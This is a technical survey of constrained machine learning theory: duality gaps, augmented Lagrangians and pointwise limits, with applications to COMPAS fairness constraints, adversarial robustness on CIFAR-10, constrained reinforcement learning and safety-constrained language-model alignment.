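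The bound scales with the square root of ν, so reducing it tenfold requires a ν a hundred times smaller. For example, with one constraint, M, β, σ and s all equal to 1, and multipliers of 0.5, the bound allows an excess of 0.43 when ν = 0.01 and 0.043 when ν = 0.0001. The theorem also uses true expectations, and the paper leaves sampling error for future work. Because the theorem assumes convexity, it does not apply to constraints on error rates or other nonconvex losses, which the 2023 theory was developed to handle.

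A similar bound holds for the minimiser for the multipliers with the highest dual value found so far, which need not be the last ones, if the step size is small enough and training is accurate. This bound has extra terms for the step size and for ρ.

In the experiments, Elenter and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units for 400 iterations. The last model and a randomised one had similar accuracy and constraint satisfaction. Both were slightly less accurate than an unconstrained network but changed their predictions less often when gender or race changed. These results are compatible with the 85 per cent figure, which counts violations regardless of size.

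The researchers varied the richness of the model by projecting the data onto fewer dimensions. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the number of dimensions grew. This agrees with the theorem. However, projecting the data also removes information from the inputs, so the experiment changed the task as well as the model.

### The closure-realization gap

Rahimi and colleagues study feasibility without assuming convexity. At the optimal multipliers, one of the dual function's slopes gives a target excess for each constraint. None of these targets is positive, and each is zero if its constraint's multiplier is positive. Any model with exactly these excesses would be feasible. But the slope may be an average over several minimisers of the Lagrangian, and no single minimiser has to match it.

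The closure-realization gap measures the worst such mismatch. Each possible slope of the dual function at the best multipliers lies some distance from the excesses of the closest single minimiser, and the gap is the largest of these distances. For models A and B, the slopes at a multiplier of 1 run from −0.10 to +0.20. The midpoint, 0.05, is 0.15 from the excess of each model, so the gap is 0.15.

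The gap is zero if the dual function is differentiable at the best multipliers. It then has only one slope there, so all minimisers have the same excesses, even if they are different functions. The dual function is differentiable there, for example, when the weighted loss has a unique best output for almost every input. Over a decomposable class, the gap is always zero because splices can reproduce any average.

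The kernel space lacks this property, and Rahimi and colleagues construct a problem in which its gap is 1/4. Two branches of predictions both minimize the Lagrangian, and a continuous function cannot switch between them. A learner that returns the wrong branch violates the constraint by 1/4, even with unlimited data.

In general, they prove that with enough samples the learned function exceeds each limit by at most the gap plus any chosen tolerance. The allowance for the objective is looser. For losses between −1 and 1 and a strict feasibility margin of 0.1, this allowance is 40 times the gap, so a gap of 1/4 gives no useful guarantee on the objective. If the gap is zero, the kernel space is PACC learnable, with a sample size that depends on the distributions.

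These results require a recovery condition. The true Lagrangian must have a minimiser in the kernel space at the best multipliers, and the minimisers of the sampled Lagrangian must come arbitrarily close to every such minimiser as the sample grows. Rahimi and colleagues give a general test for this condition, but it requires a unique best output for almost every input, which already makes the gap zero, so they had to check the example with a gap of 1/4 by hand. Their theorem also assumes a learner that solves the nonconvex training problem exactly and then picks the minimiser closest to the target excesses, but ordinary gradient descent does neither.

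### Adding a penalty to the multipliers

Another approach is to change the Lagrangian so that the right model does minimise it. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, use the augmented Lagrangian, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar studied for nonconvex problems in 1974. For a constraint with multiplier μ and excess e, the added term is

μe + αe²,

where α > 0 is a penalty parameter. Once the slack exceeds μ/(2α), the term stays constant at −μ²/(4α), which limits the credit a model can earn for slack.

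With μ = 1 and α = 3, model A has a value of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.42, B has 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.33, and C stays at 0.32. The squared term has raised the values of A, which is above the limit, and B, which is below it, so C, which is exactly at the limit, now has the lowest value and the dual value equals P. Since C's excess is zero, the multiplier stops changing.

Boero and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if the losses are continuous, the objective is bounded below and the nearly feasible parameters with low loss form a compact set. They do not restrict the input distribution or require a decomposable class. To ensure that finite multipliers and a finite penalty achieve the zero gap, they add conditions at the optimum:

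- The losses and the model are twice continuously differentiable.
- The gradients of the constraints that hold with equality are linearly independent.
- The Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction that those constraints leave open.

The curvature condition is a strong assumption for large networks because it fails if the parameters can move in some direction without changing the network's output.

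From these conditions, Boero and colleagues conclude that constrained problems are PACC learnable, not just near-PACC learnable. Their bound on the loss of optimality is (2 + Δ)ζ + αmζ², with no term in ν. However, the theorem is about the exact solution of the sampled constrained problem (ECRM).

In the earlier two-model example, ECRM picks the wrong model on almost every sample. If the penalty is small, the augmented Lagrangian needs a multiplier of about 6.25 to reproduce that choice when the better model breaks a sampled limit by 0.01, and about 62.5 when it breaks the limit by 0.001. The multiplier grows as fast as ζ shrinks, so the bound does not approach zero. A class of two models does not satisfy the smoothness conditions, but the proof does not rule out similar growth in smooth problems, because it shows that the multipliers and penalty are finite for each sample but does not bound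 them across sample sizes.

The augmented dual has a clearer benefit for primal recovery. If its value converges to its maximum with a penalty larger than necessary, and the training error ρ shrinks to zero, the successive models approach feasibility on the sample. If the multipliers also stay bounded, the models approach optimality on the sample, so the trainer doesn't need to choose randomly among them. This still assumes that training finds near-global minima.

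Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, using the same settings for the ordinary and augmented Lagrangians. The augmented version had smoother multipliers, and its last model was slightly more accurate and satisfied the constraints better. Changing the recorded gender changed 1.5 per cent of predictions, down from 7.6 per cent. Randomising over the ordinary method's models gave comparable accuracy and fairness, so the main benefit of the augmented version was that it achieved this performance with a single model.

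*Learning Samples Importance* (2026) extends a recovery analysis from the ordinary to the augmented Lagrangian. The added penalty makes recovery depend on α, which the trainer can choose, as well as on the curvature of the objective.

But the trainer then has to choose α. In the example, no multiplier makes C the minimiser if α is below 1, and the trainer would not know this threshold beforehand. A very large α can make the training problem ill-conditioned, meaning that the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Boero and colleagues multiply α by a constant at regular intervals. Rahimi and colleagues object that tuning α alongside the multipliers is a practical drawback and that the second-order conditions are restrictive.

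In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) kept α fixed while fine-tuning small language models under constraints on individual inputs. They found that performance was relatively insensitive to the value of α and that the augmented Lagrangian did better than the ordinary one. Tuning α was therefore not a serious obstacle on those tasks, although there is still no theoretical way to compute a sufficient value in advance.

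## Fairness, robustness and safety requirements as constraints

To apply the theory, someone has to express a requirement as a loss, a limit on that loss and a distribution of cases. The guarantees apply only to the resulting constraint, so for each use below we need to ask whether the constraint captures the original requirement, as well as whether the model satisfies it.

### Fairness: equal rates of predicted reoffending

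Chamon and colleagues trained a logistic classifier on COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. According to the records, 45.5 per cent of all defendants did so, and 52.3 per cent of African-Americans, who make up more than half of the sample. Because the records are based on arrests, the researchers suspected that biased sampling explained the difference. They therefore allowed the classifier to flag each racial group at most one percentage point more often than it flags people overall:

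Pr[f(x) ≥ 0.5 | group r] ≤ Pr[f(x) ≥ 0.5] + 0.01.

Here f(x) is the predicted probability of reoffending, and r is African-American, Caucasian, Hispanic or other. This is a rate constraint, meaning that it limits how often something happens. It is a one-sided form of statistical parity, which requires every group to receive a given prediction equally often.

The formula compares two averages, whereas the general problem limits one average at a time. However, the difference between the two can be written as the average of a single loss. If the group makes up a share p of the population, this loss is 1/p − 1 for each flagged member and −1 for each flagged non-member. Its average over everyone is the group's rate minus the overall rate. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, the loss can reach 19, so requirements on small groups are subject to large sampling errors.

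The table gives the recorded rates in the dataset and the predicted rates on test data, in per cent.

| | Recorded | Predicted without constraint | Predicted with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 45.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| African-American | 52.3 | 52.2 | about 40 |
| Caucasian | 39.1 | 24.1 | 39.8 |

Accuracy stayed at about 68.5 per cent. The constrained classifier flagged African-Americans at a rate 1.5 percentage points above the average, half a point over the limit. The theory allows for a small excess due to sampling. In a group of 600 people, for example, a rate of 40 per cent has a standard error of two points. However, the feasibility theorem covers a model drawn at random from all training rounds, not a single classifier like this one.

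The constraint also shifted the inflated false negative rate from Caucasians to African-Americans. A false negative here is a person who reoffends although the classifier predicted they would not. The coefficients help explain the shift. Being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending by almost 30 per cent in the unconstrained model and lowered them by 40 per cent in the constrained one.

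Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the records are. If police arrest African-Americans more often for the same conduct, a lower predicted rate corrects for that. If the records are accurate, the constrained classifier underestimates the African-American rate by about 12 percentage points. The 52.2 per cent that violates statistical parity would be acceptable under a different rule, which requires each group's predicted rate to match its recorded rate. Proving that the classifier satisfies one of these rules does not establish that the rule is the right one to impose.

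Fairness rules can also conflict. In 2020, Chamon and Ribeiro required that predictions stay nearly the same when only a person's recorded gender changes. The same rule applied to race would forbid the 40 per cent reduction in odds that helps the COMPAS classifier reach parity. They wrote that their aim was to show how to impose fairness metrics, not to judge their merits.

### A smooth stand-in for a yes-or-no loss

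The rate constraint uses a loss that is 1 if f(x) is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This loss is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. In the training step, Chamon and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from near 0 to near 1:

σ(f(x) − 0.5), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−8u)).

They still used the actual rates to update the multipliers, which therefore respond to real violations even where the sigmoid misjudges them.

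To bound the error from this substitution, they assume a margin τ. At every choice of multipliers, the minimisers of the true and the smoothed Lagrangian must give nobody in the sample a score within τ of the threshold. The model trained with the sigmoid then has a true Lagrangian within

2(1 − σ(τ)) × (sum of multipliers)

of the lowest possible value. For τ = 0.1, this is 0.62 times the sum of the multipliers, and the assumption rules out any predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A classifier that is right only 68.5 per cent of the time probably gives many people such scores. A steeper sigmoid, with 50 in place of 8, would reduce the factor to 0.013, but it would also be flatter away from the threshold, which brings back the original difficulty.

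The bound on the duality gap assumes Lipschitz losses, so it does not cover the yes-or-no loss used in rate constraints, which is discontinuous. For these constraints, the randomised model's near-feasibility is therefore better supported than its near-optimality.

### Robustness: accuracy under attack

Small changes to an image can make a classifier misclassify it. Chamon and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 85.4 per cent of test images correctly. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the change to each pixel within ε. At ε = 0.01, or 1 per cent of the pixel range, accuracy fell below 15 per cent.

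Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on attacked images. It improved accuracy under attack up to fourfold but reduced accuracy on clean images. The constrained version instead solves

minimise E[ℓ] on clean images, subject to E[ℓ] ≤ c on attacked images,

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. The resulting classifiers were much more robust than the ordinary network and more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained ones. They needed 2 to 5 times as many epochs as adversarial training. These figures are now history: in 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 under attacks three times as large, with much bigger networks and generated training images.

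In the run with ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the multiplier rose above 200 in the first phase of training and ended between 0 and 0.5, a change that a fixed penalty weight cannot make. The researchers suggest that the constraint first steers the network to a favourable region and then hardly matters. To check this, they continued training the constrained network on clean images alone. It lost some robustness but remained more robust than a network trained on clean images from a random start.

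The limit c was not straightforward to choose. A user may want a certain accuracy under attack, but c limits the cross-entropy, which is only loosely related to accuracy. A misclassified image has a probability of at most 1/2 on the right class, so its loss is at least 0.69. A model with an average loss of 0.1 therefore misclassifies at most 14 per cent of images, and one with an average loss of 0.4 misclassifies at most 58 per cent. The actual error can be much lower, and the researchers chose 0.1 and 0.4 by trial and error, much as others choose penalty weights.

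The theory assumes a fixed distribution of attacked images, but PGD images depend on the network, so their distribution shifts during training. Chamon and colleagues leave that problem aside. Any guarantee covers only the distribution sampled in training, not every possible attack. They trained the network with a 5-step attack and tested it with a 50-step attack, taking the worst of 10 restarts, so robustness to the stronger attack is an experimental finding.

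Whoever trains the network also chooses the size of attack to train against. In 2020, Chamon and Ribeiro trained a network to classify pictures of clothing. It was right on 93.5 per cent of clean images but on none under attacks of size 0.04. Training against a single larger size made the network more robust, but its accuracy still dropped abruptly as attacks grew. Training against a range of sizes made the decline more gradual.

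### Safety: limits at almost every data point

A limit on an average loss allows rare but severe failures. If a complete failure has a loss of 1, a limit of 0.05 permits one case in twenty to fail completely. When there are several requirements, each part of the data may violate a different one, so every average can be within its limit even though no part meets every requirement.

Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, apply the limit to individual cases instead:

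minimise E[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] subject to ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ c for almost every (x, y),

where "almost every" means with probability one. Chamon and Ribeiro had already included such pointwise constraints in their 2020 theory, for convex losses. They tested them on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. An ordinary network changed about 8 per cent of its predictions when they reversed the recorded gender. A pointwise limit reduced this to 0.1 per cent, and an average limit with a smaller tolerance reduced it to 0.2 per cent. In that case the pointwise form made little difference.

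With pointwise constraints, each data point z = (x, y) has its own multiplier λ(z). Boero and colleagues prove that if the best multipliers never exceed some bound κ, the sampled dual value is within

2ζ₀ + κζ

of the true one, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the two losses. The multiplier at a point is large if relaxing the constraint there would improve the optimum a lot relative to how often such points occur. Unbounded multipliers therefore mean that the optimum can depend on regions that a sample is likely to miss.

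Their example has a single number θ to learn:

minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x,

where x is random between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the answer is θ = 0, with an objective of 1. On a sample, the best θ is the smallest observed x. If x is uniform, the smallest of 1,000 values is typically about 0.001, and the objective is off by about 0.002. But suppose the probability that x is below t is e^(1 − 1/t), which makes small values extremely rare. The smallest of 1,000 values is then typically about 0.13, and the objective is off by 0.24. With a million values, the error is still 0.13. All the weight of the multipliers is on the point x = 0, so they are unbounded, and no rate of convergence holds for every distribution.

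The learned θ has a lower objective value than the true optimum because it violates the constraint at values of x that the sample missed. These values are rare, so θ would satisfy the one-sided definition from 2020, but it fails the two-sided definition that Boero and colleagues adopt.

They address this by clipping every multiplier at κ during training. They prove that the capped dual is the dual of a relaxed problem in which any point may exceed its limit, with a penalty of κ times the average excess. In the example with uniform x, this penalty is κθ²/2, and the best θ is 2/(2 + κ). A cap of 18 gives θ = 0.1, which violates the constraint for a tenth of the population. A cap of 198 reduces this to 1 per cent, but makes the term κζ in the bound eleven times as large.

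Even without clipping, the guarantee for a trained model is weaker than the requirement, because it lets the model violate the limit by any amount on a fraction ε of the data. At the usual 1/√N rate, reducing ε to one in a million takes on the order of a trillion samples. The results for neural networks also assume losses convex in the network's output, so they do not extend to rate constraints.

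Boero and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts whether a workflow of cooperating language-model agents will solve a coding task. The tasks came from MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. They limited the cross-entropy of every prediction. Compared with ordinary training, the clipped method raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0 per cent and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7 per cent, in relative terms. The average loss fell by 11.2 per cent on HumanEval but rose by 41.1 per cent on MBPP. The researchers consider this rise of little practical importance because most MBPP predictions remained correct, but it would matter to someone who relies on the predicted probabilities. The experiment shows more even performance across sources, which is relevant to safety, but it did not test safety itself.

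Anyone setting a pointwise limit also needs to know how noisy the labels are. If the same workflow sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails, no prediction can keep the cross-entropy below 0.69 for both outcomes, so a stricter pointwise limit is impossible to meet.

### Sequential decisions

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value Vᵢ is the expected total of reward i, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size for some γ below 1. The constrained problem is to

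maximise V₀ subject to Vᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every requirement i.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. The value is linear in the policy's occupation measure, the discounted time the policy spends on each combination of state and action, even though it is not concave in the policy itself. Any weighted average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy. The attainable values therefore form a convex set, as in the duality proof for learning, but this proof needs no splicing because a policy can choose actions at random.

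For networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, their Theorem 2 bounds the loss of value by

(B₀ + B × sum of multipliers) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the rewards. This bound is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a fatal move, γ is 0.99, and the constraints are too loose to matter. A perfect policy is worth 100. If the network cannot reduce the chance of the fatal move below 0.0005 per step, then ε is 0.001 and its best value is 95.3. The formula allows a loss of only 0.1, whereas the corrected one allows 10. The gap still vanishes as ε goes to zero, but long horizons require much more accurate networks than the theorem suggests.

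In an experiment by Paternain and colleagues, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal over one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. It learned to take the longer, safe route. When the researchers made the policy coarser by treating groups of squares alike, the duality gap grew, and with very coarse groups the agent learned no successful policy. The designer has to decide which bridge is unsafe and whether a 1 per cent chance of crossing it is acceptable.

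Even when the duality gap is zero, maximizing a weighted sum of rewards may not produce the desired policy, as an example by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues shows. The zero gap also depends on the environment being fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in an interval and policies are judged by their worst case. The gap disappears when the interval shrinks to a point.

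### Language models

Developers often align a language model by training it towards a high reward while keeping it close to a reference model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, add constraints on secondary qualities such as safety. In its standard form, the problem is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[gᵢ(x, y)] ≥ bᵢ.

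Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r scores helpfulness, and each gᵢ scores another quality. The KL divergence measures how far the model π has moved from the reference model π_ref.

For fixed multipliers, this is ordinary alignment with the combined reward r + λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ. If the model could produce any distribution of answers, the best distribution would be unique, because the KL term is strictly convex. It would weight each answer's reference probability by e^(combined reward/β).

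Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. One is helpful but unsafe (r = 1, g = 0), and the other is safe but unhelpful (r = 0, g = 1). If β is 0.1 and the average safety score must be at least 0.8, the optimal multiplier is about 1.14. At that multiplier, the optimal model gives the safe answer exactly 80 per cent of the time, so training does not have to switch between extremes the way it did with models A and B. Because the constraint applies only to the average, the model satisfies it while still giving the unsafe answer 20 per cent of the time.

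A real language model can only approximate this ideal distribution. Zhang and colleagues observe that iterative primal-dual methods often fail to converge, and that methods which compute the multipliers once are not optimal for the model's actual parameters. Their method is also iterative, and they prove that it finds an optimal constrained model up to an error due to the limited parametrisation. They tested it with one and two constraints on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers with human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The models used to score safety in these tests were also used in training, so any harms they fail to detect would not show up in the scores.

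Others have worked on reducing the resources needed for training and on primal recovery. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) train two models instead of three and bound both the suboptimality and the constraint violation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyses the model from the final round instead of an average over rounds. Its proof for parametrised models relies on the duality gap being zero for those models, which is a stronger property than the approximate result of 2019.

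In all these methods, the developer chooses the scoring model, the prompts and the threshold bᵢ. A learned safety score has no natural unit, so the developer has to examine the model's answers to see what a given threshold permits.
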